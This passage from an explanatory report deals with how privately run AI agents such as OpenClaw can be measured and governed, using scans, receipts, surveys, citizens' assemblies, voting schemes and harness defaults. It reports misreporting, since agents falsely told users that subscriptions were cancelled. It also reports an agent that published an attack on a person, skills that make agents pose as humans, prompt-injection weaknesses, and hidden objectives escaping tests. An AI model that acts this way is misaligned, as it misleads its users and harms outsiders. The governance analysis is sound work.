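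Owners could use receipts to check what their agents tell them. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents tried to cancel subscriptions with services that made cancelling difficult. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts, the agent told the user it had cancelled the subscription. All the models that did this had 32 billion parameters or fewer, a size people might run at home. One very small model accounted for 108 of the false reports.

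Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that an agent leaves no receipt if it avoids participating services. The design also mainly helps the owner, because the father in the iPad example could not decrypt a receipt without the user's key. It is not completely private either, because each receipt openly identifies the service's signing key and a code for the agent's token. A reader of the log might notice that one agent contacts the same clinic every week.

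Some systems of this kind already exist. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, which has run since March 2026 and stores records that two parties have signed, though Kroehl's own company still runs the registry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a signed record proves only that the signer vouched for an action, not that it happened. The record may still be useful to a court, since the signer can't easily change the story later.

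### What counterparties can count

Websites and other parties that agents deal with can observe the agents without watching their users at home. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) counted visits to one site by the assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. It included only requests that carried the assistant's declared name and that the site's network provider had verified as coming from a known bot. The name alone would be weak evidence because automated scanners forge such names while looking for leaked passwords, according to GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek*.

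This method works for companies' assistants but not for most home agents. An OpenClaw agent that opens a page through its owner's browser and internet connection may look like the owner to the site. The site's logs may also show very little of the agent's activity. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that a site may receive only one or two requests in a whole agent session.

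Figures for the web as a whole are even less specific. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that AI bots account for roughly 35 per cent of its page views but more than 65 per cent of its most resource-intensive requests. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Imperva classed more than 53 per cent of its customers' traffic in 2025 as automated, and Cloudflare put the share at 57.5 per cent of page requests in June 2026. The two companies count different things, and neither separates AI agents from other automated traffic. All these figures measure the load that automation puts on websites rather than what personal agents do.

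Better identification of agents would reduce users' privacy. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a way to fingerprint web agents, or recognise them by a combination of traits instead of a declared name. A site that can do this might also be able to follow one household's agent from visit to visit.

Agents that run on a company's computers are far easier to study than agents people run themselves. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls by agents on GitHub's cloud platform, nearly all by GitHub's own Copilot. The equivalent records for OpenClaw are scattered across the machines of people who never agreed to share them.

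### Incident reports and volunteered accounts

Public reports reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues 487 disclosures, and in 380 of them an agent itself acted. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identified 521 weaknesses from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. The largest group, 35 per cent, concerned access, such as control panels left open or overly broad permissions.

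People also describe their agents without being asked. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026, to find first-person accounts of its use.

Reports and posts can't establish how common a problem is. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and people tend to write when they are delighted or angry. Some harm goes unreported because the victim doesn't realise that an agent was involved. An entry in the incident registry may also cover one victim or thousands, so the number of entries doesn't show how many people were harmed.

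The privacy risk falls partly on people mentioned in someone else's report. Removing their names may not protect them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites attacks that recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

### Scans of exposed installations

The most direct counts of deployed personal agents come from internet scans. Security companies send requests to public internet addresses and look for the response that identifies OpenClaw's control panel. They learn where a panel is reachable, but not what the agent behind it does.

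Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports an early scan that searched for the title of the control page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers a scan by SecurityScorecard, a competitor of Censys. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, on the blog CyberDesserts (2026), reports a new query run on Censys data two months later. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much higher figure from other reports, and *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gives Censys's count for July.

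| Date in 2026 | Reported in | Scanner | Exposed OpenClaw installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Censys | 21,639 |
| Early in the year | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| February | CyberDesserts | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | Other reports | More than 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys | 63,070 |
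| July | Sabin | Censys | More than 54,000 |

The two figures for late March differ by a factor of eight, and only the rapid early growth in exposure is well established. Censys's figures almost tripled between January and March, then fell by about a seventh by July, but they came from different searches. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent between February and 31 March, probably because operators heeded public warnings, but it compares counts from two companies' scans.

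Censys found that most exposed panels still required an access token, but SecurityScorecard classed 63 per cent of the deployments it observed as vulnerable.

The scans also represent home agents poorly. By default, OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a scan does not find a normal home installation. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which scanned for servers that connect agents to tools, warns that its method may miss systems behind firewalls or on private networks. About half of the installations in the 31 March count were on the clouds of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If an operator closes the exposed connection, the installation disappears from the count, but the agent keeps all its permissions.

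### Why testing a model does not settle how its copies behave

Researchers can learn a lot without any user data by testing the parts that many agents share. A flaw in a shared harness affects every installation that uses the faulty part until its operator installs a fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw agent with four leading models and concluded that the weaknesses lay in the agent's design rather than in any one model.

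A reassuring test result is harder to apply to other people's agents. The test covers one combination of model, harness, instructions, memory and skills, and an operator can change any of these. The agent can change some of them too. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that an OpenClaw agent can add skills to itself, while the available scanners check each skill separately rather than the agent as a whole. Two agents that start out identical may therefore behave differently a week later.

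Altering the model itself weakens the evidence further. If the original refuses to write a threatening letter, a copy whose owner has removed the safeguards may still write it. Testers can examine the altered versions that people publish, but not those that stay on private machines. Findings of harmful abilities are more likely to hold for altered copies. If the original can write a convincing scam, most altered copies probably can too.

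Even for an unaltered model, tests support some conclusions better than others. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests can show that a model has a certain ability or measure its bias. But tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing gives the same answers as a model without one.

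Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to examine a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Independent testers rarely get access to the internal activity of closed models. Everyone has that access with open-weight models, which is an advantage of publishing weights, but testers can examine only the versions they can obtain.

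### Estimating how common a problem is

Inspectors can estimate how common a problem is from a random sample, while leaving most people alone. Suppose they choose 3,000 agents at random, examine their logs and find no serious violation. If a share p of all agents had committed one, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of violators is therefore about 0.1 per cent, so among a million agents, about 1,000 could still have committed a serious violation.

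The inspectors also have to recognise violations. If they missed half of them, the upper bound would double to about 2,000 agents. The 3,000 operators inspected would have to open their logs to a stranger, though the other 997,000 would keep their privacy.

Randomised response lets researchers question operators without opening their logs, while protecting each answer. For example, researchers could ask 10,000 operators whether their agent has ever sent private information to the wrong person. Each operator secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second toss.

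If 27 per cent say "yes", the researchers can estimate how many people had the problem. Half of the people answer at random, and half of those should say "yes", which contributes 25 percentage points. The other 2 points come from the half who answer truthfully, so the true rate is about 4 per cent ((0.27 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.04), with a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.7 points either way. Only about one in nine of those who said "yes" would have had the problem, so the answer reveals little about any one person.

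The protection makes the estimate less precise. If all 10,000 operators had answered directly and honestly, the margin would have been about 0.4 points. Randomised response would need roughly 20 times as many people to match that.

Differential privacy extends this idea to other published statistics. As *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) explains, it formally limits how much a published result can reveal about any individual. But the privacy loss adds up over repeated questions. If researchers asked the same operator the same question every week, with new coin tosses each time, the true answer would gradually become clear. Tracking this loss across an agent's many steps remains an unsolved problem.

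Both illustrations assume a random sample, but nobody has a list of home agents from which to draw one. Volunteers are much easier to find, but somebody who uses an agent to harass people is unlikely to offer its log for inspection. A clean result from 3,000 volunteers is weak evidence about the agents that matter most, and the 0.1 per cent bound no longer applies to the whole population.

The coin in the survey hides an operator's answer but not the decision to take part. If operators whose agents had leaked information were half as likely to join, an estimate of 4 per cent would correspond to a true rate of nearly 8 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, if people with a bad experience were keener to answer. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the margin of error without removing the bias. Some operators would also answer "no" because they never noticed the leak.

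A harness could reduce the problem without keeping a central list. Each installation could have a small random chance of inviting its owner to take part. Researchers would still miss forks that removed the invitation, and owners could decline. If installations anonymously reported each invitation, though, researchers would know how many owners had declined. No one has yet tried this on personal agents.

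### Information that nobody acts on

Critics of transparency can fairly object that publishing a problem changes little if nobody with the power to act does so. Exposed OpenClaw installations seem to support this objection. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the number of exposed installations kept rising after the first scan, which the company attributes to new users. Exposure to a newly found flaw normally falls as people install the fix.

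The pattern extends beyond OpenClaw. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that warnings and hacking campaigns have made little difference to how much important infrastructure people leave exposed online. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, adds that the number of systems running the oldest software versions hardly changed. Another example is n8n, a popular program for connecting AI models to other services. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that 76 per cent of the exposed servers whose version Censys could read had at least one critical flaw.

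Information has had more effect when it reached somebody who could use it. OpenClaw's maintainers were merging fixes for the first wave of security advisories while the second was still arriving. On 11 March, Chinese authorities restricted the installation of OpenClaw on office devices at government agencies and state-run enterprises. The order did not cover installations on Chinese commercial clouds, and CyberDesserts found tens of thousands of those still running at the end of the month. Hinton notes that insurers can see a company's exposed servers from outside, so they may be able to act too, although few people insure their home agent.

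The objection therefore applies more to information that no one receives than to transparency in general. It is also a reason to decide who will use records, and what they may do with them, before collecting them, because a log puts its owner's privacy at risk even if no forum ever consults it.

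## Letting a public decide what the agents may do

Records can show that an agent published an attack on a volunteer, but someone still has to decide whether agents should publish articles about people at all. So far, the people who write a harness's default settings and the operators who change them have mostly made such choices. To decide instead, a public needs an agreed membership, a procedure for making decisions and someone able to carry them out.

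### Who the public is

The rule can depend largely on which public decides it. For example, different groups could claim the right to decide whether agents may post in public forums. Nobody has asked all of them, but their interests suggest they would answer differently.

| Who decides | Rule they would probably favour | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Agents may post without revealing that they are agents | Readers, and the people the posts discuss |
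| Affected people | Agents must identify themselves and may not write about private individuals without consent | Operators who have had no trouble with other people's agents |
| A town with a residents' forum | Only residents' agents may post | Outsiders whom the posts discuss |
| A software project's contributors | A person must check each post and answer for it | People who only use the software |
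| All citizens of a country | Every forum must meet the same minimum, such as a label on agents' posts | People abroad |

A project's contributors have a good claim to decide what happens in their own forum, because they know it best and have to live with its rules. But the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh on its own blog, where matplotlib's contributors had no authority, so only a wider public could have made a rule covering it.

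In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should control it, but accepts several practical limits. States enforce most laws, and they are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. Public decisions take too many resources to hold one for each of thousands of systems, and the affected group may change quickly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore proposes a national citizens' assembly on the general purposes of AI, separate bodies for fields such as social care, and international forums for disputes. Groups left out of a body could challenge their exclusion.

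No vote can fully settle who belongs to the public, because somebody must first decide who may vote. A forum's members could reasonably set its ordinary rules, while a legislature sets minimum protections for outsiders.

### Legislation and technical standards

A legislature can bind everyone in its territory, including people who would never volunteer to follow a rule. In May 2023 Taiwan's legislature amended its election laws to deal with deepfakes, which are digitally faked recordings of people. According to *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026), a candidate who is the target of a suspect recording can ask the police to examine it. If the police confirm it is fake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it. A platform that fails to act within two days faces a fine from the election commission.

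In three years, nobody has reported an election deepfake through this procedure. Lin blames the safeguards that lawmakers added to protect free speech, and contrasts the law with Taiwan's separate rules on sexual deepfakes and scams. The law puts the duty on the platform that shows the recording. That feature would still suit home agents, because it could work even if nobody could trace the software that made the recording.

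Legislators can learn what informed citizens think before writing or revising a law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that in October 2025 researchers asked 202 people across the United States and 52 people from Colorado to deliberate on Colorado's AI law. The researchers compared the results with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. The Colorado group was small, and even a perfectly random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Colorado's law covers algorithms that make decisions about consumers, not personal agents.

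Much of the detail in AI law comes from technical specifications written by standards bodies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a system complies if it is certified to the relevant standards. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC drafts these standards. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, while consumer and worker organisations can take part but not vote. Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects that standards bodies leave choices about values to experts and interest groups without a democratic mandate, and cites research on how companies fight over standards that appear neutral. Adding a few public seats to the committee would bring in more views but would not put the decisions to an electorate.

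### Citizens chosen to represent the population

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and write recommendations. A deliberative poll also gives a representative sample of people time to learn and talk, but it measures each person's opinions instead of producing joint recommendations.

In 2023 Meta used a deliberative poll to ask the public about chatbots. The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. Democracy Technologies describes Meta's forums as part of a wider trend that began in Silicon Valley that year.

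A later forum dealt with agents and involved Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about using agents in medicine and finance, but were open to it if the agents protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

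The companies welcomed the results, but the announcement identifies no product that any of them changed. The lab planned a second forum with more companies for later in 2026. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions concern users more than the people agents act on, such as a seller who receives hundreds of messages from other people's agents and might have asked a different question first.

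An assembly can also advise a government. In autumn 2026, about 65 residents of Brussels joined the region's fourth citizens' assembly on climate, which is about responsible digital technology. Experts advise the residents, who write recommendations for the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The assembly's subject is much broader than AI agents, but a similar assembly could consider what agents may do in a city's public services.

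Others want assemblies on a global scale. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to build local and global assemblies into international AI governance. It published a white paper in July 2026 and was designing local assemblies in September. Neither proposal yet gives an assembly power over anyone's agent.

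### Agreement across groups and constitutions for models

Online deliberation can include far more people than a meeting. On Polis, an open-source program, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with support in every group. One way is to score each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it.

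For example, 100 operators and 100 forum moderators might vote on two statements. Ninety-eight operators and 50 moderators agree that agents may post freely if they don't send spam. Seventy-two people in each group agree that agents may post if they identify themselves. A simple count puts the first statement ahead by 148 votes to 144. Multiplying each group's share of agreement instead gives 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49 for the first and 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 for the second, so the second wins.

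This stops one enthusiastic group from passing a rule that the other barely accepts. But it may also favour vague statements that somebody then has to turn into settings, because people who disagree about details can all endorse "agents should be respectful".

In 2023 Anthropic used Polis to have members of the public write a constitution for a model, a list of principles to guide its training. About 1,000 people took part, as Tech Policy Press recounts, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started instead from an existing text, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. OpenAI has since said that it is investing in such public feedback,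 though it still decides which disagreements lead to changes.

The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, has since asked people about agents. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarises answers from more than 1,000 participants. AI was already part of their daily lives, but they were wary of letting it act on its own. These findings informed the Stanford forum. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports relatively high trust in AI companies and lower trust in governments in Asia, and the reverse in Europe. How much oversight people want often depends on which of the two they trust. So even a rule that people on both continents support might need a different enforcer on each.

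### A vote among Debian's developers

Software communities can make their own rules and apply them at once. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, held a vote in August 2026 on contributions made with large language models. Lucas (2026) had circulated a draft resolution in February that would have allowed such contributions. By the time voting opened, eight proposals were competing. Discussion lasted three weeks, from 23 July to 13 August, and voting lasted two weeks (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2026).

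Debian developers could rank the eight proposals and "None of the above". One proposal would have banned AI-assisted contributions through Debian's Social Contract, the project's statement of its basic commitments. Another was an objection to language models because of their effect on the climate. Voters preferred allowing AI-assisted work with conditions to the ban by 273 to 111 (Debian, 2026). Ranking suits a question with so many possible answers because supporters of similar proposals don't split their vote.

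The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It encourages but does not require people to disclose AI assistance, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, and whoever submits the work remains answerable for it. Contributors are also expected to understand, review and test what the AI produced, according to the resolution text quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*. An agent that submitted code unattended, as MJ Rathbun did, would not meet that expectation.

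Debian's procedure produced a clear decision, made by people it affects. But Help Net Security points out that reviewers still can't tell from a proposed change whether a person or a model wrote it. People who use Debian's software without contributing to it had no vote, though they also bear the consequences of bad code.

### A scheme that weighs supporters against objectors

All these procedures produce a text that somebody must then apply. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a vote that would directly control how much computing power an agent receives. Verified people, but not the agent, hold a special currency that they can spend to support or oppose the agent for a fixed period.

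| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x and z | The amount one person spends in support, or in opposition |
| S⁺ and S⁻ | Total support and total opposition, weighted by the number of people |
| H⁰ | The minimum total support |
| κ_start and κ_halt | The lead that support needs for a stopped agent to start, and for a running agent to continue |
| Safe | Whether an outside safety assessment allows the agent to run |
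| D | The decision: 1 to run, 0 to stop |
| Γ | A safety ceiling on computing power, which no vote can raise |
| ρ and μ | A rule that converts the lead into computing power, and a subsidy that makes it more generous |
| β | The computing power that the agent receives |
| Λ | A bond that the agent's deployer loses if the agent causes verified harm |

Each side's total is the square of the sum of square roots:

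S⁺ = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)² and S⁻ = (√z₁ + √z₂ + …)²

The agent runs (D = 1) if it is certified safe, S⁺ is at least H⁰, and S⁺ − S⁻ is at least κ_start (or κ_halt if the agent is already running). It then receives β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ)).

In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters spend 4 each and one objector spends 36. The objector spends more than the supporters' combined 20, but support still leads by 64, because S⁺ = (5 × √4)² = 100 and S⁻ = (√36)² = 36.

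Suppose H⁰ is 80 and the two margins, κ_start and κ_halt, are 50 and 30. The agent starts because its lead of 64 exceeds κ_start. In the next period, a second objector spends 4, which raises S⁻ to (6 + 2)² = 64 and cuts the lead to 36. The agent continues because the lead is still above κ_halt, although a lead of 36 would have been too small to start it. A third objector who spends 4 raises S⁻ to 100, which cuts the lead to 0, and the agent stops. The gap between the margins keeps the agent from switching on and off with every small change in opinion.

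The formula depends heavily on verified identity. If the first objector could pose as nine people who each spent 4, S⁻ would be (9 × 2)² = 324 instead of 36. The scheme also corrects only partly for differences in wealth, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. One person who spent 144 could cancel out the five supporters.

The result is more troubling if the sums reflect what each person stands to gain or lose. In the example, one person would then lose 36 and the other five would gain 20 altogether, yet the agent would run. Chandra and colleagues present this as the formula's purpose, since it favours broad support over concentrated wealth. But the harm agents do to outsiders often falls mainly on one person, as it did on Shambaugh. The scheme compensates objectors from the bond only if an audit, a court or a similar process finds that the agent harmed them.

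A signed licence on the agent's chip would enforce the decision by halting the agent when its computing budget ran out. Chandra and colleagues expect few companies to volunteer for this. They suggest that a regulator could require it, a cooperative could adopt it for its own agent, or a laboratory could use a simpler version internally. As an incentive, an approved agent's deployer would risk only the bond, rather than unlimited liability, as long as the agent stayed within its permitted limits.

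The scheme is still a mathematical model. Its main theorem assumes that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else, which would rarely be true. Chandra and colleagues think the hardest unsolved problem is that an agent could persuade the people who vote on it. MJ Rathbun won some readers' sympathy even after attacking Shambaugh.

### The people a personal assistant affects

Chandra and colleagues think the scheme suits agents that serve a definite community, such as an agent that allocates a city's electricity. They exclude personal assistants because each works for one person, so there is no group to make a decision and no opposing party.

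That describes who gives the assistant its orders but leaves out the people it affects. The car seller, the father in the iPad example and the Malaysian model could all want to object.

Personal assistants still fit the scheme badly, but for other reasons. Each errand affects different people, who may not know about the agent until it has acted, so nobody could list the voters in advance. Computing power is also a poor measure of what a personal assistant can do to others. Sending a message that reveals someone's address takes much less of it than harmlessly sorting 10,000 photographs. Home computers also generally lack chips that would enforce the licence.

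The scheme looks more useful when the vote governs a shared place instead of one person's assistant. Chandra and colleagues rate agents that maintain open-source software as a strong fit, because a project has identifiable members and can reverse most changes. A project could adapt the idea to other people's agents, although nobody has tried this. Its contributors would vote on how many automated proposals to accept each month, and its website would refuse the rest. That would ration reviewers' scarce time without interfering with operators' computers.

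### Experts and the political question

An auditor can establish whether an agent stayed within its permissions, but that doesn't settle whether it should have had them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that most ways of holding AI to account have this limit. They belong to what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called "subpolitics", politics within a closed circle such as a profession or a standards committee. Its members share methods and career prospects and settle disagreements by their own standards of evidence. People without the right qualifications have little chance to ask whether a field should use AI at all.

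Accountability also tends to come after the harm, and may concern only one decision at a time. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud in Kentucky. The authorities withdrew it, but social work remained automated and social workers had lost skills. Correcting each wrong decision would not have reversed either change. Landemore and Tang have a similar doubt about the outside evaluators that leading AI companies promised to admit in September 2026. The companies would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so rivals and governments would have little reason to trust the verdicts.

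Against the usual objection that the public knows too little, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens can decide which purposes and risks are acceptable after questioning experts who disagree with one another. They need not choose accuracy measures or training data. Deliberative polls are designed for this. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* explains that they give people basic information and options with their drawbacks. The 503 participants in the forum on AI agents reached conditional views about risky uses, which suggests they could handle the subject.

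One of those conditions also shows why expert evidence matters. Participants wanted agents to ask for approval before completing an action, but people who get many such requests, including Anthropic's testers, catch fewer of the dangerous ones as a session goes on. A public may rightly require the user's consent for anything irreversible and still choose a poor way to secure it. It makes sense for the public to set the aim and for experts to test the means, provided the public can see the results and reconsider.

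The slowness of public decisions is a harder problem than the public's lack of knowledge. Debian took about six months to go from a first draft to a result, even though its voters already understood the subject, while people can rework a harness in hours. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that an assembly set general rules and that a successor assembly meet at intervals to check whether technology has made the rules outdated. Rules about effects, such as a ban on publishing private addresses, should last longer than rules about a particular product's settings. Some people will not want to take part however well an assembly is run, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons admits that this objection is harder to overcome. Low turnout, concentrated voting power and AI delegates that vote for their owners also raise problems.

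Owners of home agents can also object that what they do on their own computers is nobody else's business. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers a general version of this objection by arguing that many people help to produce AI, often with public money and open-source code. That may justify a public say over how companies develop models, but it is a weak reason to regulate what someone's agent does privately at home. Mill's test of whether an action harms others gives a better limit there.

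*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting individual users and communities set the goals of the AI systems they use. It distinguishes guidance people have agreed to from goals technical experts impose on them. This approach protects operators from paternalism, but the people their agents deal with, such as the car seller, have not agreed to anything. A community's consent can more easily justify a rule for its members than a rule that exposes outsiders to its agents.

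### A decision with nobody to carry it out

Most large public input exercises on AI so far have advised companies that control their own models. OpenAI, for example, can rewrite its Model Spec and train its next model to follow it, and every user of its service gets the change. The Stanford forum advised six companies, but each controls its own products.

No single organisation can apply a public's decision to all the agents that people run for themselves. An assembly might decide that agents must identify themselves when they post in public. The OpenClaw Foundation could make that the default, and a model company could train its models to do it, but operators could get around both. A forum could remove unlabelled agent posts from its own pages if it recognised them. A legislature could bind operators within its borders, but would then have to find those who disobeyed. Putting the decision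 into effect would therefore take some combination of these measures.

One advantage of having no single recipient is that no company can bury the result. When one company runs the exercise, it chooses the question and may ignore the answer. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that such exercises can delay real control by making it appear to exist already, and cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta described the board in constitutional language, but the public had very little part in it.

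Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, find that AI governance already lacks a defined centre and that agents disperse it further. They would work with that structure by giving several independent bodies authority to experiment locally, with human supervision and public participation. They warn against handing governance to more automated controls. Laukkonen and colleagues also prefer many legitimate centres of oversight to one. Many centres can try different rules and learn from each other, but their rules can also conflict or leave gaps. An operator whose agent contributes to ten projects may face ten policies, and a person affected by the agent's blog may find that none of them covers it.

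A public exercise on home agents would therefore need to decide who should act as well as what agents may do. If participants say only that agents should identify themselves, everyone who could put that into practice can leave the job to someone else. Participants could instead decide that large forums must remove unlabelled posts by agents and that harnesses must label posts by default. The forums and the harness maintainers would then know what the public expected of them, and people could check whether they had done it.

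## Putting a public decision into effect on privately owned machines

Suppose a parliament, advised by a citizens' assembly, requires AI agents to disclose that they are agents when they contact strangers. Someone selling a used car would then know from the first email that they were haggling with a machine. The rule takes effect only if somebody turns it into a setting, a contract term, a refusal or a fine, and each of these reaches different operators.

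Whoever programs a public decision into agents has to settle details that the decision probably left open. For a rule about agents sending messages to strangers, the programmer has to define a stranger, perhaps as anyone the owner has never written to before, and decide whether the rule covers a message that the agent drafts and the owner reads before sending. People who voted for the same rule may disagree about both, so the programmer makes part of the decision for them.

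### Seven routes for one rule

| Route | Whom it reaches | What it costs | How an operator falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default in the harness | Everyone who installs the harness and leaves the setting alone | Little work for the maintainers, but some owners get fewer replies or worse prices | Change the setting, decline the update or use a fork |
| Vetting of skills | People who install skills from the registry | Checks on tens of thousands of skills, some of which the registry will wrongly reject | Write the skill or get it elsewhere |
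| A model provider's terms | All of that company's customers, whatever harness they use | The company has to scan private messages to find violations | Switch to another provider or an open-weight model |
| Refusal by counterparties | Every agent that wants to use the service, including forks | Detecting unlabelled agents, and sometimes turning away people by mistake | Let the agent pass as human, or use a laxer service |
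| A condition built into a protocol | Agents that use the protocol | Agreement on a standard, and little room for exceptions | Use another channel |
| Public purchasing | Public bodies, their staff and their suppliers | Higher prices or fewer bidders | Neither work for the state nor sell to it |
| A law with penalties | Everyone within the country's jurisdiction | Investigators, courts and some loss of privacy | Stay unidentified or operate from abroad |

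### Defaults in the harness

A default setting is probably the easiest way to put a disclosure rule into effect. An agent sends its messages through the harness, so a short piece of code there could add a disclosure whenever the recipient is new. According to its README, OpenClaw already protects owners by requiring their approval, by default, when unknown people write to an agent. A disclosure default would give some protection to the strangers that agents contact.

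Defaults matter most for people who cannot easily judge the alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported that most average users are unlikely to fully understand OpenClaw's security problems. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, therefore made many decisions for them. The main ones appear in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the security notes for the release, and Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

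| Feature of version 2.0 | Default | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication | On | An installation with authentication can still face the internet |
| Marking text from websites and other outside sources as untrusted | On | Hostile text can still influence the model |
| Showing what an external plugin (an add-on program) may do before installing it | On | Plugins that come with OpenClaw skip the review, and those already enabled keep their access |
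| Running commands in a sandbox, an area sealed off from the rest of the computer | Off | Commands run directly on the owner's machine unless the owner turns the sandbox on |
| Incognito conversations, which leave no normal transcript on disk | Off | The model provider still receives every message |

The features that are on by default rarely get in the owner's way, whereas a sandbox can stop an agent from reaching files it needs. A default that made agents tell strangers what they are would also inconvenience the owner, for somebody else's benefit. The security notes list no such default.

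A new default may also fail to reach people who already use the software. In version 2.0, a session from before the update keeps its old permissions unless somebody chooses new ones, which avoids breaking arrangements people depend on. If the maintainers introduced disclosure in the same way, agents already running would not start doing it unless somebody turned disclosure on.

### What skill vetting looks for

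An agent that discloses by default that it is an AI could still load a skill instructing it to pose as its owner. Most people get other people's skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, where anyone may publish. ClawHub's *Acceptable Usage* rules prohibit skills built to scam people, invade privacy or enable non-consensual behaviour, and it could also prohibit skills that make an agent hide that it is an AI.

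It would then have to find the offending skills. OpenClaw describes combining three scanners, one each for known malware, dangerous code patterns and risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions. An AI agent used their findings, along with each skill's origin and history, to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Of 67,453 skills, it classified 25,504 as suspicious and 206 as malicious.

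The scanners rarely agreed. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, and 82 per cent of the positive findings came from one scanner alone. OpenClaw attributes this to each scanner looking for a different danger. This is plausible, since the malware scanner flagged 73 per cent of the skills the AI agent judged malicious, and the scanner for agent risks flagged only 7 per cent. But these figures treat the agent's verdict as correct, so they can't show how often it was right. A user who avoided everything suspicious would also give up more than a third of the registry.

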